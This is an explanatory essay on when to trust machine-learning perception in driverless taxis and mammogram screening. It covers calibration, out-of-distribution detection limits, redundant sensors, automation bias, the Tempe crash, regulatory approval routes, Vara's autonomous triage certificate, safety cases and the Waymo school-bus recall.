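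The remedy is to calibrate separately on the cases that matter. If all 999 calibration cases are cancers, the sets will leave out "cancer" for about 1% of the women who have it. But at six cancers per thousand women screened, a programme must screen about 166,500 women to collect 999 cancers. The minimum for a 1% target is 99 cancers, with the highest score as the cut-off. The taxi company likewise needs at least 99,999 calibration encounters with people to promise at most one missed person in 100,000 encounters, so it would still have to do the testing if it used conformal prediction.

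The coverage guarantee applies only on average across images. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes the known result that, without assumptions about the data, the only way to guarantee coverage for every individual input is the trivial one of listing every label.

The guarantee also does not cover single-label sets, the outputs that a programme most wants to act on. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a model can meet a 90% target by giving both labels to 90% of patients and one wrong label to the other 10%, which makes every single-label answer false. They recommend selective classification instead, which looks for a confidence cut-off above which outputs reach a required accuracy. Accuracy among accepted outputs is the right measure for clearing mammograms, since the programme needs to know how many of the cleared women have cancer.

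All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. When Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a tissue classifier at some clinics and used it at others, the guarantee failed. It also failed when they changed only how common each label was. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

Engineers can use a related method to choose a detector's confidence cut-off so that it limits the share of objects missed. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a general-purpose detector's cut-off to miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, it missed 28–36%. Separate night-time cut-offs brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a car to brake for them all.

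Separate cut-offs also work only if the car can select the right one. In fog, a single cut-off for all weather missed 25% of objects. A cut-off for fog alone fixed this, but the software Taylor and colleagues tried for recognising the weather from camera images couldn't identify fog.

### Noticing an unfamiliar input

Many failures come from inputs unlike anything in training. One safeguard is out-of-distribution detection, in which a second program flags these inputs. Some methods flag an image when the model's confidence is low. Others measure how far the network's internal description of the image, a long list of numbers, lies from those of the training images.

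Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither a model's uncertainty nor an image's distance from the training images is the same as unfamiliarity. A model can be unsure about an ordinary figure at dusk but confident that a photograph of a sofa is a green light. An image can also be far from the training images for harmless reasons. They found that bigger models and more data don't remove the problem.

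*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) also proves that no method can work in general. It considers a learner that sees only familiar images and must produce a rule for accepting familiar images and rejecting unfamiliar ones. In use, a share α of the images, not known in advance, will be unfamiliar.

The core of the proof is easiest to see in the worst case, where the unfamiliar images look exactly like familiar ones, as a new type of tumour might look exactly like healthy tissue on an X-ray. Whatever rule the learner produces will reject some share r of these images. Its error rate in use is

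(1 − α) × r + α × (1 − r).

Someone who knew α could accept everything, with an error rate of α, or reject everything, with an error rate of 1 − α, and would choose whichever had the lower error rate. The learner's error rate is higher than this by about r when α is close to 0, and by about 1 − r when α is close to 1. Since r and 1 − r add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Extra training images don't help, because familiar images carry no information about α. Fang and colleagues show that partial overlap between familiar and unfamiliar images is enough to make learning impossible in this sense.

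Removing the overlap doesn't always help. Imagine two million possible images, of which a random million are familiar, and a learner that has seen 1,000 of the familiar ones. To the learner, almost any other image is about equally likely to be familiar or unfamiliar, so every rule gets about half of them wrong. Fang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for rules of limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain impossible without that limit, even if the learner can request any number of examples.

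Real images aren't a randomly chosen half of a larger set. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if unfamiliar inputs always differ from familiar ones by more than some fixed distance, and Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for images whose content and style are clearly different. The impossibility theorems therefore don't rule out every useful detector, only one that a company could install once and trust with every kind of unfamiliar input. The company has to say which kinds it expects and test the detector on each.

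Experiments also show that detection works well on very strange inputs but less well on subtler ones. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.9996 for the most unusual microscope slides, but at best 0.937 for one set that differed less.

Published scores can also overstate how well a method works, because researchers often adjust a detector using some images from an unfamiliar collection and then test it on other images from the same collection. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) compares this with testing on a collection that is new to the detector.

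| What the detector had to work with | Photographs | AUC, collection used for fitting | AUC, unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's full internal description | ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 |
| The network's full internal description | CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 |
| A fixed formula with no fitting | ImageNet | – | 0.891 |
| A fixed formula with no fitting | CIFAR-100 | – | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, a standard set of tiny photographs, the fitted detector did worse on new collections than the formula that used no unfamiliar images, because it had mostly learned to recognise the one collection it was fitted on. Streets contain things that are in no collection, so the last column is the relevant one.

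How well a monitor flags unfamiliar inputs also depends on what makes them unfamiliar. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs on medical and industrial images with odd marks on them. Most methods did worse when the marks looked unlike what the classifier had learned to detect. For example, with a classifier of reddish skin lesions, one common method was much better at flagging images with red ink than images with black ink. One likely reason is that many methods discount features that vary a lot among ordinary images, such as colour. If the same holds on the road, the monitor on a pedestrian detector may be poor at flagging objects that look nothing like pedestrians.

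A system can detect some unfamiliar conditions by comparing basic facts about the input with a list of tested conditions. A car's software has access to the location and time, and a scan's file normally records which machine made it. This check is simple and fairly dependable, but it would miss a smoke-filled street in a district where the company has tested the car.

### A second sensor

A second sensor can reveal a mistake that the first gives no sign of. In the earlier example, 1% of scenes contain a person, and the detector misses 10% of people and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes. Add a second sensor with the same error rates. If both report "clear", the chance that somebody is there depends on how many of the first sensor's misses the second one shares. In 100,000 scenes:

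| Share of the first sensor's misses that the second also misses | People both miss | Empty scenes both call clear | Chance of a person after two "clears" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 10 | 95,080 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 50% | 50 | 95,080 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 100% | 100 | 95,080 | 1 in 950 |

One sensor alone leaves a chance of about 1 in 970. Adding a second sensor with independent errors makes the car about ten times safer, but if the second sensor shares half the misses, the car is only twice as safe. That overlap corresponds to a κ of 0.44, between the earlier figures for two people and for two similar networks. Independence is the most important assumption in the calculation, and it is hard to check because the company needs a third source to find the people both sensors missed. Two cameras will fail together in glare. A camera and a radar are less likely to fail together, unless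 the same network interprets both or the same missing category affects both.

The benefit also depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. If the camera reports "clear" and the radar reports a person, the chance that somebody is there is about 4.4%, more than four times what it was before either reported. A car that slows whenever either sensor raises an alarm will do so in about 4% of empty scenes instead of 2%. A car that slows only when both raise an alarm will have very few false alarms but will miss 19% of people if the errors are independent, nearly twice as many as with a single sensor.

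A simpler kind of check uses physics. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) compares the main perception system with simple processing of a trusted sensor, and also checks for impossible motion, such as an object that jumps from one place to another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) addresses the harder problem of identifying which component has failed. This is harder because a contradiction between two sources shows that something is wrong, but not which source to trust.

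### Radiologists and drivers as the safeguard

When a model is unsure, the natural fallback is to ask a person, but people are often bad at catching a machine's mistakes. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to go along with a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A drop this large is alarming, even though wrong suggestions were far more common than they should be in a clinic and no patient depended on the answers.

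Showing doctors where the software found something may make them more likely to accept correct advice without helping them reject wrong advice. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 doctors chest X-rays with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. When the advice was right, doctors who saw the suspicious area marked were correct 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who got a more general explanation. When the advice was wrong, the two groups were correct 24% and 26% of the time, respectively.

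A screening programme can avoid part of this problem by having the radiologist record an opinion before she sees the model's. This takes more time, but it gives the programme a second opinion that the model has not influenced.

A supervising driver can't work that way, because she has to react while the car is moving. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people on a test track supervise a car that seemed to drive itself almost perfectly. After half an hour, a stationary car or a bag of rubbish appeared in the lane. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but didn't make them intervene. Presumably those who crashed expected the car to avoid the object, because it had dealt with everything else.

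### The crash in Tempe

The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg combined several of these failures. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, on a dry road with street lighting. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had designed the system to combine radar, lidar and camera data to identify an object and predict its path, according to KPBS (2019).

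The software had nearly six seconds to react, but each time it changed Herzberg's label, it lost the history of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports. By then, according to investigators quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the system to handle. The company was relying on the woman in the driver's seat. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, and video showed her looking for long stretches toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Given what happened on the test track, an attentive driver might not have braked in time, but she would have had a far better chance.

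The car could have slowed down without any single component being accurate. For several seconds, the software had evidence that something solid was near the car's path and that it couldn't settle on what the object was. That evidence should have been a defeater for any conclusion that the way was clear, even without the category "pedestrian". Fortune (2019) reports that Uber later told the investigators its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

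### When to act, slow down, hand over or refuse

The company or programme should decide what to do about each warning before deployment, because there is no time to do so in traffic. A workable order is to check the conditions, then the input, then whether the sources agree, and finally the output.

| What the checks find | Driverless taxi | Mammogram programme |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside those tested, such as heavy snow or a new scanner | Refuse: don't set out, or stop somewhere safe | Refuse: radiologists read every such scan |
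| An unfamiliar or damaged image | Slow down and disregard "clear" | Hand the scan to a radiologist |
| Sources that disagree, or a label that keeps changing | Slow down as if somebody were there | Hand over: a woman with a lump sees a doctor, whatever the model's output |
| No warning, but too high a chance of a missed person or cancer | Slow down or brake | Hand the scan to a radiologist |
| No warning, and a chance below the cost threshold | Drive on | Clear the scan |

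After discarding a "clear" output, the system must still allow for a person in the lane. The chance of a person remains what it was before the output, 1% in the earlier example. Schäfers and colleagues build this into their planner, which either ignores an image report whose uncertainty is above a limit or gives the report less weight as its uncertainty rises. In their tests, using uncertainty this way made the planner more robust to corrupted images. The planner still depends on the uncertainty estimate, which can be low when the model is wrong.

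Slowing down is often the best response for a car, because it gives the system time for more observations and makes a collision less harmful. At half the speed, a car needs only about a quarter of the distance to brake. Handing over control at speed is a poor response, as the test-track drivers illustrate. A remote operator can help a taxi that has already stopped, but shouldn't be relied on to keep it from hitting somebody in the next second. Handing over works better for mammograms, which can wait until a radiologist is free.

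Refusals also have drawbacks. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor makes a system safer without intervening unnecessarily. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of inputs would be tolerable in the mammogram case, where it would add about 3,000 readings to a programme that clears 60,000 scans. In a car that checks the road ten times a second, the same monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds. The car would have to wait for a warning to persist over several frames before acting on it, and the company would have to include that delay in the car's stopping time.

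## Granting permission to deploy

A taxi company that is satisfied with its own evidence about a detector may still need permission to use it. Some rules require the maker to show that a model is reliable before anyone uses it, which resembles meta-evidentialism. Others let the model run until a regulator shows that it is faulty, which resembles conservatism. These resemblances are rough because a law can permit a company to act on outputs that nobody is justified in believing.

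### Cars

In the United States, no federal official approves a new type of car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards and can order a recall. The standards cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none sets a maximum miss rate for a driverless car's detector. A company could therefore deploy an untested detector without breaking a standard, and NHTSA would have to find a safety defect before it could act. Both Zoox recalls described earlier, over smoke and over people lying beside the car, concerned software that was already in use.

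These rules come close to conservatism, perhaps unintentionally. The federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles and left the states to license drivers, but a driverless car is both vehicle and driver. To deal with this, California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and another state agency licenses the taxi service. The state can also act against a company that already has its permits, as it did with Waymo in 2026. California is therefore closer to meta-evidentialism, although much of the evidence comes from the company.

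In the European Union, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Rules from 2022 extend this to fully automated vehicles, at first only for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The authority audits how the maker manages safety, examines its documents and has the vehicle tested. Once the vehicle is in use, the maker must report problems.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation before deployment. Its safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver. The government has said the full system will start in the second half of 2027, and small pilots of driverless taxis and buses will be allowed under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026.

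Both the EU and Britain draw on United Nations regulations. The main one on automated driving, Regulation 157, covers only roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so it does not address the pedestrian case. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a much broader draft and sent it for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case from the manufacturer. UN regulations take effect at least six months after adoption, so the broader one could not apply before about the start of 2027.

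### Medical software

Most AI software for radiology reaches the American market through a route called 510(k). The maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale (the predicate). The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the evidence must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a recent example, in which the FDA cleared a DeepHealth program that marks abnormalities on chest X-rays, but only for "adjunctive" use, which means that a doctor still reads the X-ray.

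Clearance by equivalence allows a new model to be sold because it is comparable to one already cleared. This is reasonable if the first model in the chain was tested well and every later comparison was strict. But suppose the first model finds 90% of cases, and each later one may fall short of its predecessor by up to a hypothetical two percentage points. After five generations, a model that finds only 80% could be on sale, even though each was nearly as good as the one before.

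The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device, which has no predicate, can apply through the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews evidence about the device itself. The FDA authorised IDx-DR this way in April 2018 (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without an eye doctor.

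In the IDx-DR trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, staff at ten primary-care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and a specialist reading centre judged the same people from more detailed images. The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621.

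Of the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 had the disease, or about one in 23. A miss matters less here than in breast screening, where no programme would accept such a rate. The disease usually develops slowly, cleared patients are due for another test in a year, and many people with diabetes would otherwise have no eye examination. The trial is a good example of what meta-evidentialism requires, because it tested a specific claim against an independent reference standard in the kind of clinic where people would use the software.

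In the EU, medical software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has four risk classes: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb and III. For products above class I, a notified body reviews the evidence. This is usually a private company designated by a government. Makers have to publish a summary of the clinical evidence only for class III devices and implants, so outsiders often can't tell what convinced the notified body.

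The EU's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk AI systems, including on human oversight and training data. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Constantin gives the later date for medical devices. Cars mostly fall under the vehicle rules instead.

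Of these rules, only the American federal ones for cars come close to conservatism. The others require positive evidence, but the regulator still has to take something on trust under each of them.

| Rules | What has to happen before use | What the regulator takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules for cars | The maker certifies its own vehicle | The detector's reliability |
| California's rules for driverless cars | The company obtains permits | Much of the company's account of its own tests |
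| EU and British rules for driverless cars | An authority approves the vehicle | Test results that the authority doesn't repeat |
| FDA 510(k) | The maker shows equivalence to a device on sale | The evidence behind the older device |
| FDA De Novo | The FDA reviews evidence about the device itself | That other clinics resemble those in the trial |
| EU medical certification | A notified body reviews the evidence | The notified body's judgment |

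### Approving updates in advance

An approval is based on tests of one version, and a retrained network can behave differently even if it gets the same test score. But if every update needed a new approval, makers might leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will test them, and what harm they could do. The maker can then release any update that follows the plan without applying again.

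In the mammogram case, a plan might allow the maker to retrain the model for a new type of scanner, as long as the new version misses at most one cancer in 23,700 cleared scans. The plan should also limit the number of attempts and require the maker to test each one on fresh scans. Otherwise the maker could keep retraining until an inadequate version passed by luck.

In the EU, a notified body must approve significant changes to a device it has certified, and the AI Act makes some allowance for changes the maker planned in advance. UN Regulation 156 requires car makers to have a system for managing software updates, and an update that affects an approved feature may need further approval. In the US, by contrast, a robotaxi company can send a new detector to its whole fleet overnight without federal approval.

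### Vara's permission to clear mammograms alone

The mammogram case became real on 2 September 2026, when the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced that it had received class IIb CE certification for "autonomous triage". Its software may report a screening examination as normal without a radiologist reading it, and at least one radiologist reads every examination that the software doesn't clear. Constantin reports that the certificate covers only organised population screening, not women with symptoms. An earlier certificate, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software*, covered the software as an independent second reader and as decision support.

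Outsiders know little about how the notified body reached its decision. Constantin couldn't name the body, and a class IIb product doesn't need a public summary of its clinical evidence. Vara says the German study PRAIM provided an important part of the evidence. The paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 463,094 women screened at 12 sites, 260,739 of them with the AI's support. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

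PRAIM is good evidence for using the software to assist radiologists. It doesn't show what happens when nobody reads the scans that the software clears, because two radiologists were responsible for reading each scan in both groups. The radiologists also chose whether to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Two other pieces of evidence are closer to the certified use. Vara's *PRAIM*, a company article about the study, describes a simulation in which radiologists did not read the 56.7% of scans that the software had labelled normal. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* reports on a 2022 study in which Vara and two hospitals used nearly 1.2 million old images, and the software handled the scans most likely to be normal. Vara took part in both. Neither could show how radiologists perform once they no longer see the easy scans. The Spanish trial is better prospective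 evidence for leaving scans unread, but it tested different software.

Vara's certificate allows its AI to replace both readers, but PRAIM's lead investigator, Katalinic, drew a more cautious conclusion from the study. According to Inside Precision Medicine, he said that AI could probably replace at least one reader, though perhaps only for scans labelled normal.

Some of the company's figures are also inconsistent. Its press release gives 461,818 women for PRAIM instead of 463,094, which looks harmless because the group sizes in MedPath's *AI-supported mammography screening demonstrates 17.6% increase in breast cancer detection* add up to the smaller number. The press release also puts Vara's share of the German screening programme at more than 50%, while Vara's blog post about the certificate says more than 60%, but neither figure affects the safety of a cleared scan.

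### What the monitor can notice

Vara credits the certificate mainly to a monitoring system called ATMON. The company says ATMON tracks each site's cut-off, scanners, system health, and rates of cancer detection and recall. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. Vara argues that this monitoring is needed because even the best model can perform differently outside a study. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* supports this with evidence from a competitor's model. Researchers ran Google's model on live cases at 12 British sites and found a distribution shift that required new cut-offs.

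Such a monitor can take years to detect a problem, depending on what it measures. PRAIM's sites each screened about 1,900 women a month on average, so at 6.7 cancers per thousand, a site would expect to find about 13 cancers a month. If the model began to clear one in ten of them, the expected number would fall to between 11 and 12, but chance variation in the monthly count is larger than that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the site would need results from about 89,000 women, which would take nearly four years.

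Other signals are faster. If the share of scans that the model clears rose from 57% to 60%, the change would probably stand out within a month or two. A new scanner is obvious on its first day. But these signals show only that something has changed, and a model could start missing one type of tumour without affecting any of them. Pooling data from several sites would speed up detection if they all had the same problem.

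Vara also says that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the AI Act will require. But no human oversees individual cleared scans. Software monitors for signs of trouble, and radiologists take over when it finds them. It remains to be seen whether that is enough under the AI Act, since the duty doesn't apply to medical devices until 2028.

Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage immediately, and national guidelines would have to allow it. A programme director considering it can count the certificate as some evidence, because a notified body has reviewed the product. But she still needs to know how many women with cleared scans turned out to have cancer, using scanners and a population like hers. If Vara can't tell her, she can find out by running the software on her programme's old scans.

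### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, based on evidence like this, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way to write one. The argument is a tree with the main claim at the top. Smaller claims support it, and evidence supports the smallest claims. Wherever possible, the smaller claims should guarantee the larger one, not just suggest it. That usually requires a "side claim", for example that a list of hazards is complete, and the side claim needs evidence too.

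They also require evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure of this, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares how likely the evidence e would be if the claim c were true and if it were false:

[P(e given c) − P(e given not c)] ÷ [P(e given c) + P(e given not c)].

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Take the earlier test of 15,000 cleared scans with no missed cancer. A model five times better than the limit passes 55% of the time, and one that is only just bad enough to reach the limit passes 5% of the time, so the measure is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. Now take PRAIM's finding that radiologists detect more cancers with AI. Suppose this had an 80% chance of happening if unread scans were safe and a 70% chance if they weren't. The measure would then be only 0.07. (Those two chances are invented,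 and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves usually prefer rough judgments to numbers.)

A short case for the mammogram programme could claim that, on the programme's current scanners, at most one in 5,000 women whose scans the model clears has a cancer that radiologists would have found. Five smaller claims support this main claim, and each has an obvious defeater.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
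|---|---|---|---|
| The model met the limit on the programme's old scans | At most one such cancer in 23,700 cleared scans | Engineers chose the cut-off using the same scans | Repeat the test on scans that nobody has used |
| The count of cancers is right | Biopsies and follow-up | Some women moved away and dropped out of the follow-up | Trace them through a cancer registry |
| The model in use is the one that passed | Version records | The maker has installed an update | Have radiologists read everything until the new version passes |
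| New scans resemble the old ones | A trial run in which nobody acts on the outputs | The model clears more scans than it did in the test | Choose a new cut-off and test again |
| Staff will notice if performance gets worse | Daily monitoring | A small rise in missed cancers looks like chance | Have radiologists read a random sample of cleared scans |

The side claim is that these five are enough. A critic could object that a woman with a lump is at much higher risk than her scan suggests, so the programme also needs the earlier rule that she sees a doctor whatever the output.

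The last response in the table only partly works. If radiologists read 3,000 of the 60,000 cleared scans and find nothing, the rate could still be as high as one cancer in 1,000 scans, by the rule of three. The programme would have to record this as a "residual doubt", meaning one it has examined and decided to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the main claim justified when no remaining doubt would change the conclusion and people have consciously dealt with the doubts that remain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

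Confidence in the main claim can be much lower than confidence in each claim that supports it. If the five supporting claims are independent and the programme is 95% confident in each, it can be only about 77% confident that all five are true. To be 95% confident in all five together, it needs to be about 99% confident in each.

### Attacking the case

People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest asking a separate team to write a "countercase", an argument that the main claim is false. A countercase is easier to make, because one strong defeater is enough. Workshops can also help. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for machine-learning sensors, held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters.

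The number of defeaters, or objections, that a team has resolved is a poor measure of safety. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters beside the total, such as 4|5. The score doesn't measure how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. A team could turn 4|5 into 94|95 by adding and answering 90 trivial objections, while leaving the one serious objection unresolved. Reviewers therefore need to read the team's reason for dismissing each objection.

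Some defeaters are hard to find because the monitor has the same blind spot as the model. Rushby (2022), in *Models and their Validation and their Role in Perception*, imagines a car that can't see red cars. Its software predicts what the sensors should detect next and treats any mismatch as a warning. But it has no record of the red car, so it doesn't predict one, and there is no mismatch until the collision. There might be a warning if the red car hid another car, which would then seem to vanish. Rushby suggests adding a second perception system with a different design and training data. A safety case that relied on this would need evidence that the two systems rarely miss the same things.

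### Does waiting for proof cost lives?

A full safety case takes time to prepare, and human drivers kill people in the meantime. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) compares allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all of the hundreds of futures it models, starting earlier saves more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. Imperfect cars save some lives at once, and engineers can use experience from the road to improve them.

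The argument works if the cars really are 10% safer. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that Kalra and Groves assumed the cars' safety was perfectly known at deployment. In practice, a company has to decide whether to deploy before it knows how safe its cars are.

In a hypothetical country with 10,000 road deaths a year, engineers think there is a 60% chance that driverless cars would cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, and a 40% chance that they would cause 30% more. Replacing every car at once would then either prevent 1,000 deaths a year or cause 3,000 more. The average outcome would be 600 more deaths a year, even though the driverless cars are probably safer.

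Now suppose the cars do only 0.1% of the country's driving for a year. Human drivers would cause ten deaths over that distance, and the experiment would add 0.6 of a death on average. If the cars turn out to be safer, expanding the fleet to all driving will save 1,000 lives every year. Requiring proof before starting would give up that chance, and the proof might never come without the experiment.

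Deaths alone wouldn't be enough to tell the good cars from the bad ones in that year, however. The good cars would cause about nine and the bad ones about 13, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, by RAND's figures, so the injury totals would be about 630 and 910. Those would be hard to confuse, provided that injuries and deaths rise and fall together.

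Koopman and Wagner accept that a company will have to deploy on incomplete evidence, and they set four conditions:

- **Validation.** The company does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is practicable, and the results support an expectation that the cars will be safe enough.
- **Engineering rigour.** It follows established safety standards and avoids known mistakes, such as training a model on the data meant for testing it.
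- **Feedback.** It tracks near misses and other warning signs from the road, and fixes their causes without waiting for deaths.
- **Safety culture.** It doesn't lower its initial standards on the grounds that later updates will fix the faults.

Under a "positive trust balance", the company needs evidence that the cars are probably safe enough before the first one carries a passenger. It may still lack high confidence, which it has to build up through use.

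They doubt that testing alone can provide this confidence because there are so many kinds of rare event. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. A company that records 100 million miles will see about ten of them and know nothing about the other 990. Yet its cars will meet one of these situations every 10 million miles. If one encounter in ten is fatal, the cars will cause a death every 100 million miles, which is close to the rate for human drivers even before counting ordinary crashes.

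Koopman and Wagner have the better argument as long as nobody knows how safe the cars are, but some of their conditions are harder to enforce than others. A regulator can inspect test results and engineering records before granting permission. Feedback and safety culture are partly promises about the future, and a company under financial pressure may break them. A permit can turn some of these promises into obligations by limiting fleet size, requiring near-miss reports, and stating in advance which results will stop the expansion. Keeping the fleet small doesn't protect people without such controls. Uber's car was still a test vehicle with a safety driver when it killed Elaine Herzberg.

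Total deaths can also fall while some people face more risk. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must beat human drivers on average without driving negligently or shifting risk onto vulnerable people. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman adds that incidents such as driving past stopped school buses matter even if nobody is hurt. If a fleet prevented 100 deaths among people in cars but caused 60 more pedestrian deaths, it would save 40 lives overall, but pedestrians would still have good reason to object. A permit should therefore set a separate limit on harm to pedestrians.

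## Withdrawing trust after failures and restoring it

A failure after deployment doesn't by itself show that a company or screening programme was wrong to trust its model. If a programme accepts one missed cancer per 5,000 cleared scans, it should expect about 12 misses in 60,000 cleared scans. Twenty or more would be evidence that the model exceeds the accepted rate, because a model that just meets it would produce that many only about 2% of the time. Each miss shows that one output was false, but whether it also removes the justification for other outputs depends on why it happened.

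### How far a failure reaches

A failure undermines the justification for any other output that the same cause could affect. If a woman moved during her scan and blurred the image, only the output for that scan is in doubt. If a detector misses people in thick smoke, its outputs are no longer justified in smoke but still are on clear days. A fault introduced by an update affects every car running that version, and going back to the old version may fix it.

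A failure casts doubt on the whole fleet if the same fault could appear anywhere, or if the failure discredits the evidence for everything else. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a man in a wheelchair, and engineers find that the people who labelled the test recordings had overlooked wheelchair users. They may have overlooked other kinds of people too, so every test result that relied on their labels is now weaker evidence.

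Usually nobody knows the cause of a failure on the day it happens. The cautious policy is to withdraw trust wherever a plausible cause could affect the model's outputs, and to restore it as the investigation rules causes out. The withdrawal should go no further than that. Stopping every driverless taxi because of a fault that appears only on freeways, for example, would move passengers into human-driven cars, which crash more often if Waymo's figures are right.

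### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 some Waymo taxis began stopping for these buses but driving on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. A software release dated 20 August had changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. The system sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the bus, so the taxi drove on to get out of the way. The rule about making way for buses was older than the release but had not caused this behaviour before it.

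Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may have been waiting for the update, which took until 17 November to reach the whole fleet, but that can't explain violations after that date. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one on 12 January 2026, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a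 Waymo vehicle* reports another on 25 March.

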